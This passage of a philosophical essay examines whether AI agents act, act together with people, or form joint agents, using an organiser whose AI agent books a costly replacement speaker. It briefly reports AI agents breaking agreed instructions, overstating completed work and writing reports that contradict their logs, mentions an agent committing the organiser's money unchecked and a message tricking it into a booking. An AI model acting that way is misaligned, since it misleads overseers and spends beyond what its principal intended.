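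Refusing to call AI systems agents also has risks. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), people who insist that only humans can be actors will miss how institutions now exercise authority through AI systems and how this disperses responsibility. It proposes recognising the systems as actors without granting them moral agency or legal personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further for one kind of case, an AI system that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. In such a case, there may be no company left that could use the system to avoid responsibility. The paper proposes giving the system itself a form of legal personhood, following maritime law, which allows a claimant to proceed against a ship. Most AI products, however, have a solvent maker, and for these "agency washing" is a danger.

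### Can everyone be wrong about who is an agent?

Timaite and Castelle harshly criticize experiments on whether language models deceive people. In some of these, the researcher instructs a model to want an outcome that deception would help bring about, then reports that the model deceived. They think the researcher has treated the model as an accountable agent before the experiment starts. They compare such researchers to Azande witch-doctors in Central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune.

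Timaite and Castelle's comparison of researchers to witch-doctors is awkward for their own theory. We think the witch-doctors were mistaken because there were no witches, whatever anyone believed. But Timaite and Castelle write that language models are agents for, and only for, the researchers who ascribe the relevant qualities to them. If ascribing agency is enough to create it, these researchers are not mistaken about agency, though their experiments may still be bad.

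Elsewhere they set a stricter condition, predicting that AI agency will become coherent only when people consistently hold AI systems accountable or the law does so. On this version, an isolated ascription of agency can be wrong, just as it can be wrong to salute a man because he is wearing a rented uniform. Fenoglio (2026) develops a position of this kind in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences. No test of an isolated system could show that it occupies such a place, however capable it is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that place.

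This explains how one person can be mistaken, but a whole society can be mistaken too. Suppose a society does not let slaves answer for themselves in court or anywhere else. The Georgetown dissertation's view implies that their agency has been damaged, which seems right. But we also want to say that the society was wrong about the slaves even before anyone changed the rules, and that requires some fact about them that did not depend on the rules. The capacity for agency that James Griffin claims slave and feudal lord share would be such a fact. Similarly, a society that fined thermostats would be wrong about thermostats.

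Timaite and Castelle's own tests for accountability support the same conclusion. The two ask whether users would praise or blame an AI agent, whether users think it can truly answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one back. Blame seems pointless to Timaite and Castelle because current models do not keep learning, and they doubt that a model's later explanations have much to do with what produced its earlier output. Both reasons concern what the systems can do. There would be some point in complaining to an AI agent if it kept a record of the complaint and acted on it next time.

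*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats accountability as an engineering problem and sets out a research agenda for agents that give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve. If engineers built agents with these capacities, people would still have to decide whether to recognise the agents as accountable. But the capacities would give them a reason to do so, which they don't have with a thermostat.

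### Licensing

Anicker and colleagues call conferring agency "social licensing", and stress that only some entities can receive such a licence and only some can grant one. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to grant such licences formally. They cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate within a limited domain, alongside an insurance regime. Licensing suits their purposes because it can settle who is accountable for an accident before one happens, without anyone having to decide whether the car has beliefs.

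A driving examiner also confers a status, but only after watching the candidate drive. The licence permits the candidate to drive but doesn't give her the skill to do it. Similarly, an account of agency as status can explain why we permit some AI systems to take on open-ended tasks, but not why some of them succeed. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, and it is hard to believe that the company's researchers conferred more standing on them for the first job than for the second.

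When people ascribe agency, they can also overlook the difference that matters most for initiative, which is whether a system set its own goal or chose only the means. In one version of Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI system decided on its own to seek power and also chose how to do so. Participants rated it no more causal than the system that had chosen only the means (78 against 80, not a significant difference).

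People have also delegated work to AI systems without waiting for licences. Timaite and Castelle all but guaranteed that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because they thought it absurd to hold the systems of the time accountable. The many people who took up Codex in 2026 evidently found they could delegate work to it without first deciding whether it was accountable for that work.

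Timaite and Castelle can reply from their own grid, which lists flexibility alongside accountability. Enfield defines flexibility as a capacity, whether one individual has it or several people and things share it. They can therefore accept that capacities explain why some systems succeed, and insist only that capacities don't amount to agency until somebody holds their possessor to account. This claim is much milder than denying that agency is a property of individuals, and some individualists could accept it. Sharon Krause's essay *Agency* takes a similar middle position. She thinks agency involves both a person's initiative and its effect on the world, and the effect depends on how other people respond to the initiative. An invitation to lecture leads to a booking only if the recipient treats it as an invitation.

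### Who booked the speaker?

The replacement speaker will ask the organiser for the 900 euros, since the AI agent has no money of its own. If the organiser asks the agent why it spent so much, it will write a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what happened. She can take back the card, but that protects her without making the system answer for anything. By Timaite and Castelle's standard, the AI agent was not an agent that night. The organiser should obviously answer for the booking, perhaps along with the company that sold her the product. The status view is a sensible way to decide who answers for the booking, but it also has to count whoever answers for it as the one who acted, and the organiser was asleep when the booking was made.

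If the city had licensed such systems to engage speakers for up to 1,000 euros and required insurance against bad bookings, the same system, doing the same things, would have a better claim to be an agent. These rules would make a real difference to what it could do in the organiser's name, because that depends on what other people will accept. They would not affect its ability to detect the cancellation.

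## Can a person and an AI system act together?

The organiser slept through the booking, but that alone does not show that she took no part in it. When a couple drive from Lyon to Naples in shifts, they make the whole trip together, including the stretches that one of them spends asleep on the back seat. Perhaps the organiser and her AI agent run the lecture series together in the same way. This would not commit anyone to the hybrid-agency thesis, because people who do something together are still agents themselves. (Some philosophers think that such people can also form a further agent, a group with a mind of its own, but two friends can paint a house together without one.)

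### Dancers and picnickers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle. It starts to rain in a park, and everyone runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second case, the same people make the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together.

Coordination doesn't distinguish acting together from acting side by side. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, imagines two antisocial people washing dishes next to each other in a small kitchen. They have to coordinate closely, and may politely anticipate each other's movements, but each is only doing his own washing-up. AI agents can coordinate with even less awareness of each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave language-model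 agents a store for their notes, described as a convenience for the agent's own use, and didn't tell them that another agent existed. All four models tested read a partner's intermediate result when it was in the store, but they differed in whether they left such results there themselves: two always did, one did in 9 of 50 runs, and one never did in 100. The paper concludes that none of this establishes an intention to coordinate. So if the organiser and her AI agent work smoothly together, that is not yet evidence that they act together.

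Philosophers use "shared intention" to name whatever makes two agents act together rather than merely side by side, and they disagree about what it is. Searle thought that people who act together each have a we-intention. A picnicker running to a shelter from the rain intends only "I am running to the shelter". A dancer who makes the same run as part of a performance intends that too, but derives it from the we-intention "we are performing this piece". Searle took we-intentions to be primitive, meaning that they cannot be reduced to ordinary individual intentions and beliefs about other people. His counterexample to such a reduction is a class of business-school graduates who believe, with Adam Smith, that people help humanity by pursuing their own profit. Each sets out to do his part by getting rich. The graduates have the individual intentions and beliefs about one another that the reduction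 requires, but they are not acting together to help humanity.

A we-intention is still a state of one person's mind. A man pushing a stalled car can intend that "we" push it even if the woman beside him is only stretching her calves. The organiser could therefore have a we-intention about the lecture series whatever goes on inside the AI agent. To share an intention with her, the agent would need one too, and Searle's account rules this out because he regarded we-intentions as a biological phenomenon. Without the biological requirement, it would still be hard to tell whether the agent had a we-intention, because Searle treats it as a primitive state, with no parts that an engineer could look for.

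Margaret Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, holds that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together. If Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, but not if he were a stranger going the same way. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to keep pace. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be committed, and neither can cancel it without the other's agreement.

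Gilbert does not build shared intentions out of personal ones, so an AI system would not fail her test merely because it lacked ordinary intentions. But it would have to be able to owe the organiser something. Although she says these obligations are not moral ones, whoever has them must still be open to criticism for letting a partner down. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that promise what they cannot deliver, notes that computer scientists first used "commitment" for an agent's persistence in its own intentions and only later for a social relation between agents. An agent with no memory between sessions can easily promise to send the organiser a reminder in March, but it may have neither kind of commitment.

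A different problem is that, for Gilbert, no party to a joint commitment can withdraw from it unilaterally. The organiser can revoke the mandate whenever she likes, and it would not be a delegation if she couldn't. Delegating to someone and acting together with him therefore look incompatible, even when the delegate is human. That seems wrong, because an employer and her secretary can surely organise a conference together. Gilbert could answer that the two agreed at the outset that one of them could end the arrangement. Many philosophers, however, find her rule against unilateral withdrawal too strong.

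### What Bratman asks for

An AI system is more likely to meet the conditions for acting together in Michael Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), which requires neither a primitive kind of intention nor obligations between the parties. Bratman begins with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has decided to go but left other questions open, such as how to get from the airport to the house. The plan puts her under rational pressure to work out the means in time, to avoid conflicting plans, and not to reconsider the visit without new information.

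Bratman's idea is that ordinary intentions of this kind amount to a shared intention if they have the right content and the right connections. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

- each intends that they travel to Boston together;
- each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention (so neither plans to throw the other into the boot of the car);
- each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, with each responding to the other along the way;
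- each will keep this intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does;
- all of this is largely out in the open between them, a requirement that philosophers call common knowledge.

Subplans mesh when both can be carried out. If one person plans to paint the house green all over, the other plans to paint it purple all over, and neither intends to compromise, they don't share an intention to paint it. Their reasons can differ, however, as when rival parties pass a law together even though each finds the other's motives unacceptable. The partners also don't have to think all this through. They may consciously intend only to act together, and the rest can be implicit in how they are disposed to react, for example by being annoyed with themselves when they get in the other's way.

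Bratman accepts that partners often have obligations to each other, but denies that they must. The members of a string quartet who have all been reading Ayn Rand can insist that they owe each other nothing and still play beautifully together. He also points out that a pillager can hardly have a right to his lazy accomplice's help in looting a village. Gilbert replies that the accomplice does owe him that help, in her non-moral sense of owing.

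Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could also be sufficient. People who apply his account to AI systems sometimes forget this.

### Whose idea was it to rake the leaves?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argued that people already collaborate with machines. He wrote about self-driving cars and military robots. Other philosophers feared these machines would act so independently that nobody could be responsible for the harm they did. Nyholm thought these philosophers had the wrong kind of agency in mind, and he ranked the kinds of agency by what an agent can do.

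Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal on the basis of representations, as when a robot roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them into a bucket. An agent has principled agency if it also follows rules in pursuing its goal, as a footballer tries to score without using his hands. If a referee who can stop play is watching, the footballer's agency is also supervised and deferential. Responsible agency, the highest kind, requires an agent to understand criticism and either defend what it did or change its ways on principle. Each kind may be limited to a particular domain, such as traffic.

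Nyholm places self-driving cars at the supervised level of agency. They navigate by their sensors, obey traffic rules, and have to defer to a passenger or to the engineers who update them, but they cannot discuss their reasons. (A language-model agent can at least produce such a discussion.) A small child is at the same level but has a much wider range of activities.

Supervision alone doesn't make a collaboration. In Nyholm's view, a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own, because she plays on her own initiative. But if a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm thinks the two are collaborating because the child is serving the parent's goal, even if she does most of the work. He thinks the car resembles the child raking leaves, since it doesn't decide to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers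 set its safety standards. To find the responsible human, he would ask questions such as who supervises the car and who can stop it.

This would count ordinary supervised work as collaboration. When a landlord asks a plumber to mend the boiler and checks on the work, the plumber is serving the landlord's goal under supervision, but we would not normally say that they mended the boiler together.

A standing delegation makes the contrast harder to apply. Nyholm describes an action as initiated by the party whose goals or wishes it is based on. This works well in his examples because the person who has the goal also decides when to act: the traveller wants groceries and gets into the car. But suppose the parent says in September that the lawn should stay clear of leaves until Christmas. One day in November, while the parent is at work, the child decides the lawn needs raking and rakes it. The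 raking is based on the parent's goal, but the child decided when to do it.

The parent and child are collaborating if what matters is who set the goal, but if what matters is who decided to act now, the child is raking on her own, just as she plays on her own. We would probably say that she raked the lawn *for* her parent, not *with* her parent. The supervision has also changed. Nyholm defines supervised agency as requiring an authority who watches what the agent does and can stop it or take over. The parent can still stop the child but isn't watching. Nyholm might accept a parent who inspects the lawn in the evening, since he counts engineers who monitor a car's performance and update it as supervisors. But his case for calling the raking a collaboration relies on the parent being there to monitor and regulate what the child does.

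Deciding by the goal also means that a system's maker can count as a collaborator. Nyholm noticed that a traveller may set the goal while the car company determines the means, so the car seems to be collaborating with both. Companies that make language models also have preferences about means. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour it intends its model Claude to have, and Anthropic says the document directly shapes what Claude does. If the lecture-series agent runs on a model like this, its tendency to book a speaker without asking may come partly from the model's maker, and the organiser would then be collaborating with a company that doesn't know about her lecture series.

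### The passenger and the car

In a 2020 reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that such machines have supervised agency, but denies that this makes them collaborators, because acting together requires a shared intention. Since Searle's and Gilbert's accounts of shared intention exclude current AI systems from the start, he uses Bratman's, which he thinks gives Nyholm's view the best chance.

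Köhler discusses one of Nyholm's cases, in which a passenger supervises a self-driving car and would take over if necessary. For the two to share an intention, each would have to intend that *they* drive home. But the car can do everything we want from it if it intends only to drive to a certain address and the passenger intends to use it to get there. Neither then has an intention about what the two of them do. So a machine can have supervised agency without sharing an intention with its supervisor. Köhler concludes that people use such systems as instruments, much as the police use dogs.

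Bratman's account was designed for equals, so it might seem unfair to apply it to a passenger and her car. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extends the account to cases where one party has authority over the other. The one in charge intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as subplans, and to revise any subplans that don't fit them. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know all this. This describes an obedient AI agent quite well, but the extension adds these requirements to Bratman's conditions and changes only how the subplans come to mesh. Each party still has to intend that they act together, which the car has no need to do. Shapiro himself favours a weaker account, on which the participants only have to accept a shared plan. Köhler answers that the car could do its job without accepting a shared plan either.

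He is right that supervised agency does not guarantee a shared intention, but he says only that most AI systems will not need one, which leaves open whether some could have one. He also treats Bratman's conditions as necessary, but an AI system that fails them might still act together with someone in another way. His example is a car, which, unlike some AI systems, doesn't write to the person using it about plans such as next month's programme.

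*Acting with AI* (2026) is more categorical. It uses Bratman's conditions to help decide who should be liable when AI agents cause harm, and asserts that current AI systems form no we-intentions and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, so they create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The work it cites in support dates from 2004. Language-model agents can state plans and revise them on request, so the conditions are worth re-examining for these agents.

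### Checking a language-model agent

Bratman's conditions are for planning agents, whose plans are fairly stable. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) examines how much of a plan a language model should commit to before it acts and looks again. If it commits to too much, its actions may fail because its assumptions were wrong, but committing to too little requires many more model calls. The paper treats the level of commitment as a setting for designers to choose. A person who keeps changing her plans for no reason is open to criticism, whereas an AI agent that does so may just have the wrong setting. But if we define intentions by what they do, it shouldn't matter much how the plans became stable.

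*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these models have the intentionality that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world, this would not show that the model does so intentionally. That seems right, so an AI agent's use of "we" in an email to the organiser is poor evidence of a shared intention. Bratman, however, characterises intentions by their role in organising thought and action, so on his account we should look at what the agent does with its plans.

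In the Boston example, someone who intends that they travel together has a reason to help with the other's luggage, because her intention covers the other's part as well as her own. We can test similarly whether the AI agent intends that *they*, the agent and the organiser, run the series. Suppose the organiser is supposed to introduce the speaker, but her train breaks down. An agent that aims only to fill dates will do nothing, whereas one that aims to keep the series running may find somebody to stand in for her. But an agent that regarded the organiser as just another item on the schedule would do that too. Passing the test would show that the agent's goal is wider than its own task, but not that the goal is about the two of them.

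The organiser may fail this condition more clearly than the agent does. Köhler's passenger intends to use the car, whereas many people who delegate work to an AI agent just want it off their desks. It also isn't obvious that anyone can intend what two parties do, since the philosopher David Velleman has argued that we can only intend what we take to be ours to settle. Bratman answers that someone can intend a joint activity if she is confident enough that the other will do his part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to intending to sunbathe this afternoon because you expect sunshine. The organiser may well be confident that the agent will go on booking speakers, but we can have the same sort of confidence in the weather, so this confidence isn't enough to make the agent a partner.

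Partners also act by way of each other's intentions, and each gives up if the other does. A standing delegation fits these conditions poorly. Suppose the organiser loses interest in the series and tells a friend so by email, but forgets to tell the agent. A human partner who saw the email would ask her whether they were still doing this. If the agent keeps booking speakers, it is following her instruction but not acting by way of her intention, because she no longer has one. If the agent stopped working, she would probably install another and carry on, unless she had reason to think that only this one would do.

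Language-model agents do better at meshing. If the organiser tells her agent that she is saving money for a big event in June, it can revise its plan for the spring. The agent does most of the adjusting, but Shapiro's extension allows for that. Still, Bratman requires each party to *intend* that their subplans mesh. An agent with that intention would try to find out the organiser's subplans before spending 900 euros, rather than merely accept corrections after she discovers a conflict. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* notes that, for Bratman, acting on a shared intention also requires the intention to lead to the activity through public mutual responsiveness. The organiser could not respond to anything while she was asleep, although she could have earlier in the year.

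As for common knowledge, the agent has access to the organiser's instruction and her correspondence, and she can read its plans. But *Empty Commitments* cites studies from 2026 in which AI agents agreed to instructions about how to proceed and then broke them, overstated the work they had completed, or wrote reports that didn't match their action logs. People do these things too, and we still manage to act together with them. It is harder to see how the organiser could know that the agent intends that they run the series, when philosophers disagree about whether it intends anything. She can learn how it tends to behave, but only functionalists will think this tells her what it intends.

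The lecture-series agent, as described, does not meet Bratman's conditions, mainly because it pursues the goal without checking whether its plans fit the organiser's or whether she still has the goal. Both faults look fixable. The organiser could instruct the agent to ask about her plans before any large commitment and to check every month that she wants to continue. Butterfill argues that people can make a theory of shared intention true of themselves by living it out, which involves taking its norms as an ideal. Dough, by contrast, may rise as a theory of baking predicts without taking the theory as an ideal. With the new instructions, the agent would conform to Bratman's norms much better, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it was living by them or only behaving as they require.

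### A choreographer and her dancers

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, denies that acting together requires a shared intention. He imagines a ballet company of narcissists under an authoritarian choreographer. Each dancer intends only to dance his own part, and would be delighted if the others didn't turn up and he had the audience's full attention. The dancers still perform the ballet together, even though they share no intention.

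On Salomone-Sehr's account, we act together if and only if our activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. A plan can do this through shared intentions, or through a central planner who divides it up and assigns the parts, as a choreographer does. Workers on an assembly line can act together even if none of them cares what the factory produces, and so can commuters who follow footprint stickers on a station floor without realising that somebody put them there to prevent collisions. He is even inclined to include a dancer who thinks she is performing a solo because the choreographer has hidden the other dancers from her.

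The plan has to explain the actions in the right way. In one of his examples, a mother plans for her two children to do their share of the housework by cleaning their rooms. Before she can tell them, their father, who only half listened to her plan, gets from it the idea of making their son clean his room as a punishment. The boy's little sister, who copies everything he does, cleans hers. The mother's plan has caused both children to clean their rooms, but they aren't carrying it out, because this isn't how she planned for it to work.

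Salomone-Sehr wasn't writing about AI, but Nyholm's side can use his account to answer Köhler. The organiser can be the central planner, whose plan assigns the agent to engage speakers and herself to host the evenings. Neither needs any intention about what the two of them do. The plan can also leave the timing to the agent, since Salomone-Sehr allows plans that prescribe a goal without specifying the steps. When the speaker cancelled and the agent found another, the plan worked roughly as the organiser had meant it to. If a speakers' bureau had instead sent a message that tricked the agent into booking one of its clients, and this had happened to fill the empty date, the agent would have been like the child who cleaned his room as a punishment.

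Salomone-Sehr's account still requires an AI participant to have some intentions, because each participant's part must be an activity, which means that it must be intentional under some description. He excludes honeybees for this reason, and if someone ties you up and drives you to New York in the boot of a car, the two of you have not gone to New York together. Anandi Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have intentions, would presumably exclude the AI agent too. But it is much easier to believe that the agent intends to engage a speaker than that it intends that *they* run a lecture series. Anyone who accepts List and Pettit's functional definition of an agent should have little trouble attributing the first intention to it.

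Köhler could still say that the organiser is using the agent as an instrument, but on the minimalist account someone can use a participant as an instrument and act together with him at the same time. The authoritarian choreographer more or less does this with her dancers. Salomone-Sehr also accepts that British prisoners of war acted together with their Japanese captors to build the bridge over the River Kwai, although the prisoners were under threat.

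That may be a reason to want a richer notion of acting together, because people usually expect a partner to help when something goes wrong and to care whether both are still committed to the shared activity. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, suggest that some interactions with AI systems may fall between mere tool use and proper social interaction, and they look for asymmetric forms of joint action among these cases. The lecture series fits this description. The organiser and her agent are carrying out a common plan, and the agent adjusts its part to hers when she asks, but they lack the mutual dependence and openness that Bratman describes.

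### Did they book the speaker together?

Even if the organiser and the agent run the series together, they may not have engaged the replacement speaker together. Suppose two friends are painting a house, and one of them goes out and buys a very expensive brand of paint. They are still painting the house together, but only one of them bought the paint. Similarly, if the AI agent can act at all, it engaged the speaker as its part in a project that it may share with the organiser.

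Her objection to the booking depends on what kind of shared action this is. If they were partners in Bratman's sense, she could complain that the agent had made a decision that affected her plans without finding out what they were. The complaint would be fair even if she liked the speaker and the price. On the minimalist account, she has less to complain about, because the agent did what her plan assigned to it and she left out a limit on fees.

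Neither account settles whether she owes the speaker 900 euros. If two friends were painting a house together and one charged the paint to the other's account, the other would want to know who had given her permission, and the fact that they were painting together would not answer that question.

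## Can a person and an AI system form a single agent?

Two friends who paint a house together remain two agents, however well they coordinate. But when a company sues a supplier, many people would say that the company itself is suing, even though most of its employees have never heard of the lawsuit. Perhaps the organiser and her AI agent also make up a single agent, and it was this combined agent that booked the replacement speaker. Her being asleep would then matter no more than a company's managers being asleep when its night shift sends out a parcel. Unlike the hybrid-agency thesis, this claim allows the organiser to be an agent herself as well.

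Philosophers have two models of how a person and an AI system could form a single agent. The pair could be a small group with beliefs and goals of its own, as a company is supposed to have. Or the AI system could be part of the person's mind, so that the single agent is just the person, with part of her mind outside her head. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, write A+E for a collective agent that consists of a person A and a system E, and A[E] for a person whom the system extends. They take the distinction from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold.

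### Companies and committees

List and Pettit define an agent as something with representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, and they think some groups meet this definition. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues for this from how social scientists explain events. Economists model a firm as a single rational actor, and theorists of international relations often treat the Cold War as a game between two players. List thinks that if we can't explain what a collective does without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have provisional reason to believe it really has them, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because physics needs them. He thinks workers on strike, by contrast, remain separate agents.

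List and Pettit use the theory of voting to answer the objection that a company's goals are only shorthand for its managers' goals. Suppose a committee of three runs a lecture series, and its rule is to book a speaker if and only if she is interesting, affordable and reliable. Each member doubts that a proposed speaker meets one of these conditions.

| | Interesting? | Affordable? | Reliable? | Engage her? |
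|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on every column, it declares the speaker interesting, affordable and reliable, and then unanimously refuses to engage her. To avoid contradicting itself, it could vote only on the three conditions and let the decision follow from them, but it would then engage a speaker whom every member wanted to turn down. Formal results that List cites show that a group can't usually keep its views consistent if it settles each question only by what its members think about that question. So although the committee's decision depends on its members' opinions, a statement of that decision isn't just a summary of what they wanted.

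The three committee members in the example need not all be human. The committee could give one of its votes to an AI system that reads reviews and compares fees, and still reach a decision that no member would have made alone. List's view allows this. He regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware", such as votes and procedures, and he expects new technologies to blur the boundaries between social, electronic and biological hardware. Philosophers already discuss mixed groups. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a conference programme, opens with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

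The organiser and her AI agent have no procedure like the committee's. The agent decides while she is asleep, she can overrule it when she wakes up, and their views never combine into a third set. The agent's representation of an empty date and its goal of filling it explain the booking, and the organiser's opinion of the fee explains the argument the next morning. Attributing a belief or goal to the pair would add nothing to either explanation.

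Someone who sees the series only from outside, such as a speakers' bureau, might find it useful to treat "the lecture series" as a single actor that fills its dates quickly and pays well. For Dennett, that usefulness would largely suffice to make the series an agent. List treats it only as evidence that the series meets the conditions for agency, and anyone who can see how the arrangement works internally has better evidence that it doesn't.

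List also points out that people constitute a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist and run. He compares the designers of an AI system to parents, whose grown-up child is a separate agent. The organiser similarly started her agent without becoming part of it. The two could still form a group, but they would have to do more than she has done.

### Otto's notebook

The other model does not require a group. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) introduces it with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotation, we would call the rotation part of the player's thinking. Clark and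 Chalmers see no good reason to describe rotation on the screen differently.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto's with an identical brain, but with "51st Street" written in his notebook, would walk to the wrong place. They conclude that Otto himself is a combination of an organism and its external resources.

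Clark and Chalmers name four features that make the case of Otto's notebook convincing. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what is written in it, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They doubt whether past acceptance is necessary. They also think another person, such as a secretary or a waiter who knows one's favourite dishes, could hold some of one's beliefs, so in principle an AI agent could as well.

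Suppose, then, that the organiser always checks the AI agent's log before doing anything about the series, and always trusts it. If a belief doesn't require past acceptance, she believed that the agent had engaged a new speaker as soon as the entry appeared in the log. It doesn't matter that she was asleep, since Inga keeps her beliefs while asleep too. Yet the organiser was astonished the next morning. Her case suggests that Clark and Chalmers should keep the condition of past acceptance, which they were unsure about, at least for devices that write their own entries.

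Even if we credit a person with a belief stored in her AI system, a decision made by the system would not be hers. Otto relies on his notebook for the museum's location, but he would be alarmed to find a note in someone else's handwriting saying that he had bought a painting there.

Clark has since applied the idea to language models. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes have argued that models that search a store of documents before answering show engineering practice converging with the extended mind. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also identifies automatic endorsement as the main way in which human–AI teams fail. A sensible user checks the model's answers, so by the 1998 standards, which require automatic endorsement, she is consulting the model rather than extending her mind with it. Accepting the answers unchecked would better satisfy those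 standards, but it would be a bad way to use the model.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold avoid this difficulty with their notion of an "AI extender", whose outputs the user need not endorse automatically. The extender must be non-autonomous, although the person and the extender together are autonomous. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on. She gets around the city very competently but would be lost without the app. They contrast such extenders with autonomous systems like a delivery robot, which would count as another party to the work rather than part of the person who sent it.

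### The pencil that could add

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a coupling–constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a thinker from its close connection to her. On their reading, Clark would say that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The neurons that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

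In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognition must involve at least some content that doesn't derive from social convention. Otto's note is about a street because people have agreed on how to use words and numerals, but his thoughts are about things without any such agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from electronic devices, citing as evidence that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varying conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and mobile phones cannot. AI systems now do all three. They may still do them differently from brains, but we can no longer infer this from the abilities themselves.

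The charge of fallacy is a little unfair to Clark and Chalmers, who rely on the notebook's role and not just its closeness to Otto. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher also reject the charge, but they think it raises a good question about when cognition does spread across a coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its semantic activity, which is roughly what it does with meanings. A mathematician takes responsibility in this way when she notices that her sum is wrong and reaches for the eraser, but it is hard to see what the pencil contributes to that.

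If only roles matter, we need to know how similar two roles must be. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that parity arguments lead either to "cognitive bloat", in which far too much counts as part of the mind, or to a deadlock over how finely to describe the roles. "Stores information that guides action" fits Otto's notebook, but it also fits the telephone directory. A finer description excludes both. In human memory, for example, old items interfere with new ones, and people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were told, but neither effect occurs in notebooks.

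Robert Rupert, who pressed these points, prefers to say that thinking depends heavily on the environment but takes place in the organism. His *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) compares this to historical explanation. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, the organiser can't run the series without her agent, but it could still be described as something she uses.

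Telakivi and colleagues point out that resolving this dispute would not settle who the agent is. Even if an external device carries out part of someone's thinking, we still have to ask whether she controls what she does with it or it is manipulating her, which is the more important question for delegation.

### Three criteria for one agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) draws on both models to argue that humans and AI systems can form genuine collective agents, even though it regards the AI systems as having no consciousness or understanding. It sets three criteria:

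- **Goal alignment:** the parts pursue a unified set of goals, and the AI system's objectives fit human values reliably and not just on the surface.
- **Functional complementarity:** each part contributes something the other lacks, so that together they do what neither could do alone.
- **Stable interactivity:** the connection lasts, and the parts keep adjusting to each other as circumstances change and errors come to light.

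The paper contrasts a human–AI collective with two familiar kinds of system. In a multi-agent system, only the parts are agents. Several trading programs, for instance, may exchange market data without pursuing any goal as a group. In a multi-system agent, such as a human body made up of cells, only the whole is an agent. A human–AI collective would be neither, because the whole is supposed to be an agent while the human remains one and can steer the system's goals. This category is less novel than the paper suggests, since List and Pettit's companies are also agents that contain agents.

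The paper requires that an AI system be inseparable from the processing of the whole and indispensable to it, a condition meant to exclude search engines and telephone directories. It also distinguishes weak equivalence, where human and machine work in parallel and only their results resemble those of a system that doesn't combine the two, from strong equivalence, where continuous feedback in both directions merges their work into one process. Only strong equivalence yields a collective agent. The paper says that a diagnostic system whose recommendations match those of doctors has only weak equivalence. But it later presents a radiologist and a tumour-detection system as a successful integration, because she learns to interpret its confidence levels and errors, and feedback refines the system. The exchange of corrections seems to distinguish the two cases, which would make stable interactivity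 the most important condition.

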